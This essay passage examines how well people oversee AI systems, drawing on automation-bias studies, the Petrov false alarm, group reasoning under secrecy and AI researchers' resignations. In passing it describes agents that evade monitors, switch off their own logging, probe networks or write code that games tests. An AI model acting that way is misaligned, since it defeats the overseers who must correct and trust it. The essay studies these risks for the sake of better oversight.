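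An overseer who always defers has c = 0 and w = 0. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, this overseer scores 95%, more than the reviewer in the table, but catches none of the 50 errors in every 1,000 answers.

Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in oversight. Suppose that overruling the system means halting an agent's action, that a needless halt costs one unit, and that a missed error costs K units. Halting a wrong action costs nothing. Review then beats deference if

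K × e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 5%, and a missed error does ten units of harm while a needless halt does one. Always deferring to the agent misses all 50 errors and does 500 units of harm. The reviewer misses 20 errors and makes 38 needless halts, which do 238 units of harm. The reviewer therefore makes more mistakes than the agent would alone (58 rather than 50) but does less than half the harm. If a missed error is more than about 46 times as bad as a needless halt, this reviewer does more harm than halting every action would, and the company should not run the agent on such tasks until its errors are rarer or easier to catch.

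The same ratio determines how much evidence an overseer needs in a single case. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, a clue must be over 19 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones to make an error more likely than not. An unfamiliar coding style falls far short of that threshold, but a line in which an agent switches off its own logging might easily exceed it. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless halt, a clue only twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones is enough to justify stopping.

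All of this depends on knowing the error rate for the kind of case at hand, which Kasparov mistakenly treated as zero. A monitor that is wrong about 5% of ordinary logs could be wrong about half of the logs from a new kind of agent. The average error rate would be even less informative about an agent trying to avoid detection, because such an agent would look for cases in which the monitor fails.

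### Checking a system that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested how well people do this. Both of their studies used a system that answered 75% of the questions correctly. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with very strict grammar. Most participants knew little about any of these subjects.

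In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first answer with a probability, questioned a chatbot running an older OpenAI model, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. The researchers had collected the chatbot's own answers beforehand, and these were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

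Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the chatbot's answer every time. The chatbot was wrong in 192 cases, one per person, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. The first percentage is only 2.1 times the second, but it had to be more than 3 times as large for participants to beat 75%, because the chatbot was right three times as often as it was wrong.

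Even the 38% figure overstates how well participants did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer when the participant asked, after getting the question wrong earlier. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. The other 12 involved factors such as slips and prior knowledge. Catching contradictions is useful, but it would not work on a system whose wrong answers were consistent.

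Reading arguments for both answers had no clear effect on overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. When the chatbot was wrong, however, people who had read them did significantly better. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. The arguments seem to have made people less ready to follow the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. A typical participant who read them multiplied the odds on the chatbot's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5 for one who didn't, and the study found no clear sign that readers got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, that looks more like a lower threshold for overruling the system than better discrimination. A lower threshold could still be useful where missed errors do serious harm, but the readers' final probabilities were less accurate on average,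 because they were less confident in a chatbot that was usually right.

The second study was a much more serious attempt to give people what they needed to check an AI's answers. The participants were 106 British freelancers, who were paid $17.50 per question and given 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated a new probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online, without AI, before giving a final probability. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

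The lists did not help. People who received them scored 73%, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better lists might have worked.

More worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching a question for 20 minutes than before, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of the last 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim leading up to it.

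An overseer could easily trust a wrong answer after checking only the parts that are right. For example, GPT-4 might answer a legal question by stating four rules correctly but misapplying one of them. Someone who looks up the four rules would find them all correct and feel reassured, even though a right answer would have passed the same checks. They would catch the error only by looking up how courts apply the rule that GPT-4 misapplied.

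Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they scored 73%. Two of them got about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answer, though another two got 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people do better without AI, but its results suggest that those who saw the AI's answer didn't get the full benefit of their own research. If GPT-4 and an unaided researcher made unrelated errors, they would agree on about 62% of the questions and be right on 89% of those, and each disagreement would be a reason to look further. People who start from the system's answer lose much of the benefit of this comparison, which is one argument for having them reach their own view first.

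Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a chatbot had done better than both the chatbot and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. This suggests that the successful participants had often answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. That strategy is sensible as long as people know things the system doesn't, but they will have less to contribute as systems learn more.

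Greater capability can also make a system more persuasive when it is wrong. The same paper describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which models of different strengths argued to a judge for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, so the judges' accuracy fell as the models improved. Real systems are not wrong half the time, and a stronger one usually makes fewer errors, but it may argue for those errors more persuasively.

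### Expertise, effort and attitudes

Psychologists found the same pattern long before chatbots. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments that they knew to be completely reliable contradicted it.

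Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans alongside what they believed was an AI's grade. When the suggested grade was right, radiologists graded about 80% of the scans correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%. Experienced AI testers may similarly resist more bad advice than new ones but still follow a lot of it.

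*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. The experimenters randomly varied how good the first three suggestions were, whether participants who flagged an error also had to supply the correct answer, and whether good performance earned a bonus. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks by an international group of experts.

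People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct answer to reject one. Because participants were randomly assigned this extra work, the result is strong evidence that the effort caused the difference. Many review tools create the same imbalance by requiring one click to approve an action but a written explanation to reject it.

The result for attitudes is harder to interpret. Sceptical participants found errors more reliably and were more accurate, but the experimenters did not assign anyone to be sceptical, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. Scepticism also helps most when errors are common. By the arithmetic above, a sceptic who improved the results in an experiment with many bad suggestions might make them worse with a system that is wrong 1% of the time. A company that wanted to select sceptics as reviewers should first test whether they can tell good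 outputs from bad ones or merely object more often.

### Overseeing agents

Supervising an agent is harder than checking a single answer, because the overseer has to follow a long series of actions and is often also the person who wants the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents wear down the abilities that oversight requires. Agents ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Agents also produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them.

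People facing a more capable system take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions are tempting because they usually hold. But they fail in the cases an overseer is there to catch, such as when an agent departs from its plan or writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

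The paper also raises a longer-term concern about skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". One is that a reliable machine gives its operator little practice, but hands over control when something has gone wrong and the operator most needs skill. If a developer stops writing code and only approves it, c may fall while the agent's improvement raises the ratio the developer has to reach.

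*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation or from self-reports. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, since most of what a good agent proposes deserves approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) gives a less gloomy picture of how people use its coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, so the change could be better oversight or just a different style of working.

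### Do people perform worse against stronger opponents?

If Kasparov played worse because he was in awe of Deep Blue, other competitors might also do worse against someone much better. The best-known evidence is *Quitters Never Win* (2011), in which the economist Jennifer Brown found that skilled professional golfers took about 0.8 more strokes per tournament when Tiger Woods was playing than when he was absent. The effect was larger when he was on a winning streak and disappeared during his slumps.

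In *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars*, Connolly and Rendleman (2014) argued that Brown's statistical methods were flawed, and found no convincing sign of the effect after correcting them. Woods tended to choose difficult and prestigious tournaments, so it is hard to separate his influence from that of the course. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) avoided this problem in *Peer Effects in the Workplace* by using the random assignment of golfers to playing partners. A partner's ability made no detectable difference, and their main analysis ruled out an effect of more than 0.043 strokes for each stroke by which the partner was better.

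Brown thought golfers tried less hard against Tiger Woods because they had little chance of winning the top prize. That explanation would not apply to overseers, because a reviewer doesn't compete with an AI system for prize money.

Chess offers a more detailed measure, because a computer can rate every move. In *The Queen's Gambit* (2023), Bilen and Matros found that top players did worse in games against a dominant champion. They also did worse in their other games at the same tournament if the champion was far ahead of the field, but could do better if the gap was small. The result for direct games is weak evidence of fear, because a stronger opponent creates harder positions, in which anyone would make more mistakes.

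To isolate the effect of belief, researchers have to change what people think about their opponent without changing the opponent. Maass, D'Ettole and Cadinu (2008) did this in *Checkmate?*, although they were studying gender stereotypes, not differences in strength. They had 42 pairs of men and women, matched for ability, play chess online. Women reminded of the stereotype that men are better at chess played much worse when they knew their opponent was a man, but not when they believed the same man was a woman.

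This result has not held up well. *Female Chess Players Outperform Expectations When Playing Men* (Stafford, 2018) examined more than 5.5 million tournament games and found that women did better than expected against men, the opposite of what the experiment would predict. Smerdon, Hu and colleagues (2020) disputed Stafford's analysis and found that women did do worse against men in tournaments. The question remains open, and the evidence from golf and chess gives little support to a general rule that facing someone better makes people perform worse.

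There is better evidence that a source's reputation changes how much weight people give its advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same numerical advice but varied whether they were told it came from an algorithm or from other people. Participants generally moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals moved less than ordinary participants, which made their forecasts less accurate. A powerful AI system is therefore more likely to affect how much overseers trust its answers than how well they can think in its presence.

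### Stanislav Petrov's reasons to doubt

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether it was real. He reported that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

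Petrov was in a weak position to contradict the satellite system, which existed because no person could watch the missile fields. But he had several reasons for doubt that didn't depend on the warning. He expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, since five would invite retaliation without preventing it. He knew the system was new and its builders had rushed it into service. Staff checking the satellites' visual images could not make out a launch. Ground radar showed nothing either, though this was weak evidence at first, because the missiles would not yet have come over the horizon.

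The number of missiles shows how one clue can outweigh a system's record. Suppose, using invented figures, that one real attack in 100 would begin with only a handful of missiles, but that half of all false alarms would look like this. The clue would then be 50 times as common in false alarms as in real attacks, and a false alarm would be the more likely explanation even if such warnings were normally right 95% of the time. Petrov's doubts about the system, which had only a short record, further strengthened the case for a false alarm.

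In later interviews he put the odds at about even and described a gut feeling, so his reasons may look tidier now than they did that night. His story is famous because he turned out to be right. An officer who dismissed a true warning for similar reasons would now be an example of overconfidence. It is also unclear how close the world came to war, because Soviet leaders would probably have wanted radar confirmation before launching their missiles.

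Petrov could compare the warning with what he knew about American strategy and the satellites' faults. Kasparov had only the board and his opinion of Deep Blue, so he had nothing to correct him when he overestimated it. A person reviewing an AI agent can make a comparison like Petrov's only if they know how the automated monitor tends to fail and have some evidence that does not come from the agent, such as a record of network traffic that the agent cannot edit.

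## What do isolation and secrecy do to a team's reasoning?

An overseer who is unsure about an AI agent's log can ask a colleague. This helps most when the colleague knows something different or tends to make different mistakes. If the two have read the same summary and can't discuss the case with anyone else, the second opinion may add little. Most of the evidence on how groups reason comes from experiments with students who met for an hour or so. The evidence on AI companies is mainly press reports and what staff have chosen to say in public.

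### Three ways to be cut off

Physical isolation confines people to one place, as on a submarine or at an Antarctic station. It hardly applies to AI developers, who go home at night and read the news.

Staff at AI companies sign confidentiality agreements, and the companies limit who may know about an unreleased model. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, which describes *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight people who left leading AI companies, 不懂经 (2026) says that a company may let departing staff keep shares they have already earned only if they promise not to disparage it. OpenAI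 removed such terms from its standard departure papers in 2024, after press reports about them.

A social life confined to colleagues is harder for outsiders to see than secrecy, because no rule requires it. Long hours and a shared worry can be enough to produce it. It probably describes only some AI developers. A researcher may have many friends outside the industry but be unable to tell them what happened at work, or may be free to talk but know nobody outside the industry.

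### Discussion and extreme views

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, asked management students how much risk a person should take in various dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company. After discussing the dilemmas, groups mostly recommended more risk than their members had recommended alone. In later experiments, discussion sometimes made groups more cautious. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported in 1969 that French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and that their mildly negative view of Americans became more negative. These are examples of *group polarisation*, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned.

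This happens partly because people hear new arguments. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example with seven arguments for option A and four for option B, all equally convincing. Each of three people knows all four arguments for B but only five of the seven for A, so everyone slightly prefers A. When they pool what they know, each person hears two new arguments for A and none for B, and leaves with a stronger preference for A.

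That change is reasonable, since A has more in its favour. It becomes a mistake when people count an argument again each time a colleague repeats it, or move towards the group's view to fit in. For example, three testers who have read the same alarming transcript may each treat the others' alarm as confirmation. A product team whose members all saw one reassuring demonstration could grow more confident in the same way. After a week of separate meetings, the two teams might be further apart even though neither has run a new test.

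### What only one person knows

Stasser and Titus also tested whether discussion can lead a group to choose a good option that looks bad to every member at first. Students read about three candidates for student president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones. The other two had four of each, and the remaining facts about all three were neutral. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members read the same good ones. These groups still had all the facts between them, so they could have discovered that A was the best by sharing what they had read.

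In an experiment described by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 83% of groups chose candidate A when every member had read all the facts. When the experimenters divided the facts among members so that they started out favouring candidate B, only about a quarter of groups chose A, and most chose B.

Simple probability explains much of this. If each person who knows a fact has a chance p of mentioning it, and k people know it, the chance that it comes up is

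P(mentioned) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p is 30%. A fact that one person knows then comes up 30% of the time, and one that all four know comes up 76% of the time. On average, the group would hear 2.4 of A's eight good points and 3.0 of the four bad ones. Stasser and Titus argue that people also tend to mention facts that support their current favourite, which would make the discussion even more one-sided.

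The result has held up well. Lu and Yuan, cited in *Group decision making*, found that groups were eight times more likely to get the right answer when every member had all the information. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that groups still usually chose the worse option even when members shared the same aims and could earn money for choosing well. Sharing every fact isn't always enough either. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading partial information, then a written discussion containing all the facts. Most still missed the best option because they judged the new facts to suit their first preference.

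Confidentiality rules can scatter information in the same way. Suppose only an AI company's biology testers may see the biology results, only its security team knows that the model probed a network, and only its training team knows that the model had already seen some of the test questions. Each finding seems tolerable on its own. Everyone at the release meeting has read the same summary, which leaves out all three findings, and they mostly discuss the summary.

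Teams deciding whether to release a model may be especially prone to overlooking evidence. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* used a murder mystery to test whether groups overlook fewer clues when they believe they have enough evidence to identify the culprit. Groups that believed this did better than groups that thought they could only make a judgement. People deciding whether a model is safe enough to release can usually only make a judgement too.

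### Doubts that nobody voices

People can also know something important and keep quiet. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968), smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Of those who each sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who ignored the smoke, only 10% did. Many of the students who didn't report the smoke had decided it was harmless, perhaps steam.

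A team can approve a release that everyone in the meeting has doubts about, if each person hides their concern and takes the others' calm as reassurance. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. It differs from ordinary fear of the boss because each person wrongly believes that the others have no doubts.

People find it much easier to disagree with a group when they have one ally. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several of his assistants had given the same wrong answer aloud. People went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one assistant gave the right answer. Asch's participants were among strangers and nothing depended on their answers, so they may have given in more easily than a safety tester would. However, they could also disagree without risking their careers.

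### Groupthink

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups under pressure can come to value agreement more than a realistic view of their options. The danger is greatest when the group has little contact with outsiders and its leader states a preference early. Members then censor their own doubts, take silence as agreement and pressure anyone who objects.

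Irving Janis's best-known case of groupthink was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba and were defeated within three days. President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger had opposed the plan in writing but said little in the decisive meetings, and later blamed himself for it. Secrecy also kept the planners from consulting government specialists who could have told them how unlikely a Cuban uprising was.

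Experiments have supported some of Janis's theory but not its central claim about closeness. Matie Flowers (1977) found that groups whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more facts, but that the members' closeness made no clear difference. Carrie Leana (1985) also found that domineering leaders narrowed the discussion, while members of close groups held back less than members of looser ones. Janis had chosen his cases knowing how they ended, which made it easy to find symptoms in the failures. Roderick Kramer (1998) used records released later to argue that Kennedy had mainly been weighing the political cost of cancelling the invasion. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about an AI company's chief executive who opens a meeting by backing the launch date than about a testing team whose members like one another.

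### Sixteen opinions that count as two

Even a group that shares everything and speaks freely can be less informative than its size suggests. Suppose n people each estimate the same number, for instance the chance that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. Their estimates are equally reliable, with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

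σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 16 colleagues are worth | 1,000 colleagues are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between colleagues' errors (r) were 0.5, the 16 staff whom Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 would provide as much information as about 1.9 people with independent errors, and adding more colleagues could never raise that above 2. Adding one equally reliable outsider with unrelated errors would raise it to 2.9, provided the company gave that person's judgement about 35% of the weight rather than an equal 1/17 share. Even an outsider whose error variance was four times as large would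 add 0.25, about twice as much as an unlimited number of extra colleagues.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Measuring the real correlation would take many past questions whose answers are now known, because it depends on whether people tend to be wrong together. Agreement alone doesn't show this, since people also agree when the evidence is clear. Shared errors are more likely if people ran the same tests, discussed them before answering and own shares in the same company. Outsiders who can't see confidential results may be so much less reliable that their independence adds little, which is one reason access for outside reviewers matters.

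### Crews and mission control

Some of the closest studies of isolated teams come from simulated space flights. In Mars-500, which ran from June 2010 to November 2011, six men lived in sealed chambers in Moscow for 520 days to simulate a mission to Mars, with delayed communications. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, asked each man every week about conflicts. The crew reported 41 with mission control and 8 with one another. Two of the men accounted for 85% of the reports, while another two showed no distress or disturbed behaviour throughout. The man who reported the most conflicts had scored lowest on a test of how far people present themselves in a flattering light, so others may have had conflicts they didn't report.

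As the mission went on, the Mars-500 crew also told mission control about fewer of its needs and problems and made more decisions alone, Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues report in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (2021). This sometimes left mission control unable to give useful advice. The researchers found a similar pattern, which they call "detachment", in a 120-day simulated flight to the Moon with three women and three men. That crew made 320 phone calls to mission control in the first ten days and 34 in the last ten. *Living on the edge* adds that detachment can develop into shared resistance to advice from the ground.

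Fewer calls may also be a sign of competence. A new crew has many questions, and the Mars-500 crew had learned to solve problems by itself without harming the mission. Each crew had only six people, and the studies tracked mood and communication, not whether the crew's decisions got worse.

Like mission control, an AI company's board or regulator depends on what the team chooses to report, and a team that feels it understands the work better than outsiders do may report less. But unlike a space crew, AI developers can phone a regulator without a delay, and they can resign.

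Confined crews are in one way better off than AI testers who must keep their work secret. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* studied 64 people in simulated missions, most of them at a NASA facility where crews had weekly private conversations with a psychologist and with their families. An AI tester may see their family every evening but be forbidden to tell them what the model did that day. The tester may not be allowed to tell a therapist either, unless the employer has arranged confidential therapy that permits it.

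### Resignations in protest

Several researchers left AI companies in protest during 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two departures in February. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote about repeatedly seeing how hard it was to let values govern actions, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon, according to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It*.

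Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew the most attention. Coxon had worked on training models at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that Coxon's posts about leaving reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote in the posts that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private (The Washington Times, 2026).

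One news report suggests that some people at AI companies privately shared fears they were reluctant to voice in public. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a *New York Times* report published in the *Straits Times*, quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Connor Leahy, whose organisation lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had been afraid of seeming too alarmist.

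These accounts describe a gap between what staff say to one another and what they say in public. The chat messages suggest that colleagues at Anthropic often shared their doubts with each other, and the accounts don't show staff hiding doubts from colleagues, as happens in pluralistic ignorance. If Coxon is right, the gap misleads outsiders, such as legislators who hear only the softened version. But people who share Coxon's fears were more likely to confide in Coxon and to reply in the chat, so neither source shows how many staff feel this way. The gap also seems to have narrowed quickly. Evan Hubinger, who was still working at Anthropic, responded by saying publicly that there was a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade.

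Resignations also change who is left to make decisions. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 staff, 400 are seriously worried about its models. Each year, 25% of the worried staff and 5% of the others leave. The company hires no replacements, and nobody changes their mind.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried | Chance that a random panel of five includes at least two worried people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
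| Start | 400 | 600 | 40% | 66% |
| After 1 year | 300 | 570 | 34% | 56% |
| After 2 years | 225 | 542 | 29% | 46% |
| After 3 years | 169 | 514 | 25% | 36% |

A staff survey would show concern falling steadily, and an executive might conclude that the company's safety work had reassured people. The last column shows that a worried person on a release panel becomes much less likely to have anyone there who agrees, which matters because of Asch's finding about allies.

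A resignation can also persuade people who stay. If just 48 of the 570 unworried staff, about one in twelve, became worried in the first year, the worried share would return to 40%. After Coxon left, staff at several companies urged their executives to pause development, and some formed a group to hold companies to their safety commitments. This shows that worried people spoke up more, but not that others changed their minds. Only repeated surveys of the same people, including those who leave, could separate the two effects.

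Staff also move between companies. reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* says that Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Coxon later said that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had. If enough worried researchers make the same move, that difference could arise even if neither company influences anyone's views.

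Whether a worried person does more good by staying depends on whether managers act on their concerns. The eight former employees in 不懂经's account had lost faith in changing their companies from within, and staff complained of leaders who listened carefully, promised change and then did nothing. People who changed something had more reason to stay, so interviews with people who left would tend to miss them.

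### When colleagues are also friends and therapists

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan's article in *Asterisk* magazine, describes what can happen when one group supplies nearly everything in a person's life. The rationalists are a community devoted to thinking more clearly, and many of them worry about AI. Brennan, a member of the community, interviewed ten people associated with various groups around it. Several of those groups had gone badly wrong.

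At one of these, Leverage Research, researchers lived together and mostly dated and made friends within the group. Leverage also helped with their mental health crises. Its research teams kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier teams couldn't tell how strange the others' beliefs had become. Some researchers came to believe in demons. Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends outside the community, and to check the community's widely held beliefs with someone they didn't meet through it.

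The advice makes sense even for groups that are nothing like a cult. Someone whose manager is also their landlord risks their home by disagreeing at work, and someone whose friends are all colleagues will probably hear the same opinion from each of them. The article is weaker evidence about how often this goes wrong, because Brennan set out to study groups that had failed. Leverage was also not an AI company. Most interviewees blamed the groups' beliefs more than their isolation, and one suspected that rationalist groups are no more dysfunctional than others, only more interesting to read about.

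Brennan also describes good experiences. One man who was depressed and unemployed joined a shared rationalist house, where he became happier and learned to program. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a former researcher at an AI safety institute recalls doing some of their best research there and meeting many lasting friends in the same circle. Brennan found that groups stayed healthier when they worked on something with a visible result, such as software. AI companies do plenty of work like this, but a safety team may wait a long time to learn whether it correctly predicted how a model would behave after release.

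Close teams can also reason better than strangers. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (1996), in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. Groups that included people who knew each other were the most likely to name the right suspect when each member held clues that the others lacked, while groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. People who knew each other pooled their information, whereas strangers tended to add up their opinions. Familiarity therefore helped with the problem Stasser and Titus had identified, although these groups had not spent years living and working together.

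Companies also have a strong reason to keep some details from the public. Publishing exactly how a model could help someone make a pathogen, or describing a software flaw before anyone has fixed it, would help attackers. This is a much weaker reason to keep those details from the people deciding whether to release the model, because they can't weigh a danger they haven't heard about.

Secrecy between teams can improve their judgement in one respect, because teams that can't discuss their work are less likely to copy each other's mistakes. If the biology testers and the security team separately conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had discussed it first. But if each team has found only half of a problem, they have to talk to each other to discover the whole problem.

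## How do enormous stakes and prior commitment affect reasoning?

Colleagues who tell each other everything they know can still make a bad decision if they all want the same answer. At an AI company, the answer to a safety question can affect employees' pay, their standing and the fate of a project they have worked on for years. Many employees also believe that a mistake could kill everyone. Researchers have tested whether high stakes make people think more carefully by offering volunteers large sums for solving puzzles. The evidence on why people persist with a project comes from studies of students and professional sport, and from history, above all the building of the atomic bomb.

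### Do large rewards improve thinking?

In the best-known experiment from *Large stakes and big mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009), 87 people in rural India played six games that tested memory, creativity or motor skill, such as repeating a sequence of lights. The experimenters randomly assigned each person a maximum payment of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. Someone in the 400-rupee group who did very well in every game could earn about as much as a typical villager spent in five months. This group did worst, earning roughly a fifth of the money available to them, while the other two groups earned more than a third.

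In another experiment, 24 MIT students could earn up to $300 on a task instead of $30. The larger prize made them faster at tapping two keys in turn, but worse at finding numbers in a grid that added up to 10. Very large rewards may therefore improve performance on tasks that need only effort but worsen it on tasks that also need thought. However, the Indian groups had only about 29 people each, and none of the games involved weighing evidence.

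A much larger experiment found no such harm, but hardly any benefit. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, a scan detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women test positive. A woman with a positive scan has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people guess far higher. A reviewer makes the same mistake if they feel 80% sure about a flagged log when the correct figure is 14%.

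Enke and colleagues gave some students the chance to win a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, which was more than a typical month's income for them. The larger bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the problems, but their error rates did not clearly change in five of the six tasks. Even with the large bonus, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong. Students clearly improved only on a test of resisting tempting but wrong first answers, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The 68 researchers and economics students asked to predict the results had expected much bigger gains.

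Spending longer on a problem doesn't help much if the method is wrong. Anthropic's staff could have cared a great deal about their survey on Claude Opus 4.6 and reread every answer without noticing that they had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk.

### Wanting a particular answer

In these experiments, people earned money for being right, whereas an AI company's staff may earn more if a model is judged safe enough to release, whether or not it is. *Motivated reasoning* is the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a case that seems reasonable to them. Motivated reasoning should therefore do the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is before a release.

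Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested this with the papers from a real lawsuit over a road accident. Students played either the injured motorcyclist or the driver and guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. When they learned their role before reading the evidence, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the drivers'. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was only about $7,000. Pairs who knew their roles from the start also failed to settle more often (28% against 6%), which cost them money. Knowing their role while they read seems to have changed how the students interpreted the same evidence.

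Someone who owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason to read its test results favourably. They also have a reason to take bad results seriously, because a serious accident could ruin the company. But shares give people less reason to worry about harm that falls on outsiders or that comes after they have sold. Safety researchers have interests too. A person who has spent ten years warning about AI would lose some standing if it turned out to be easy to control.

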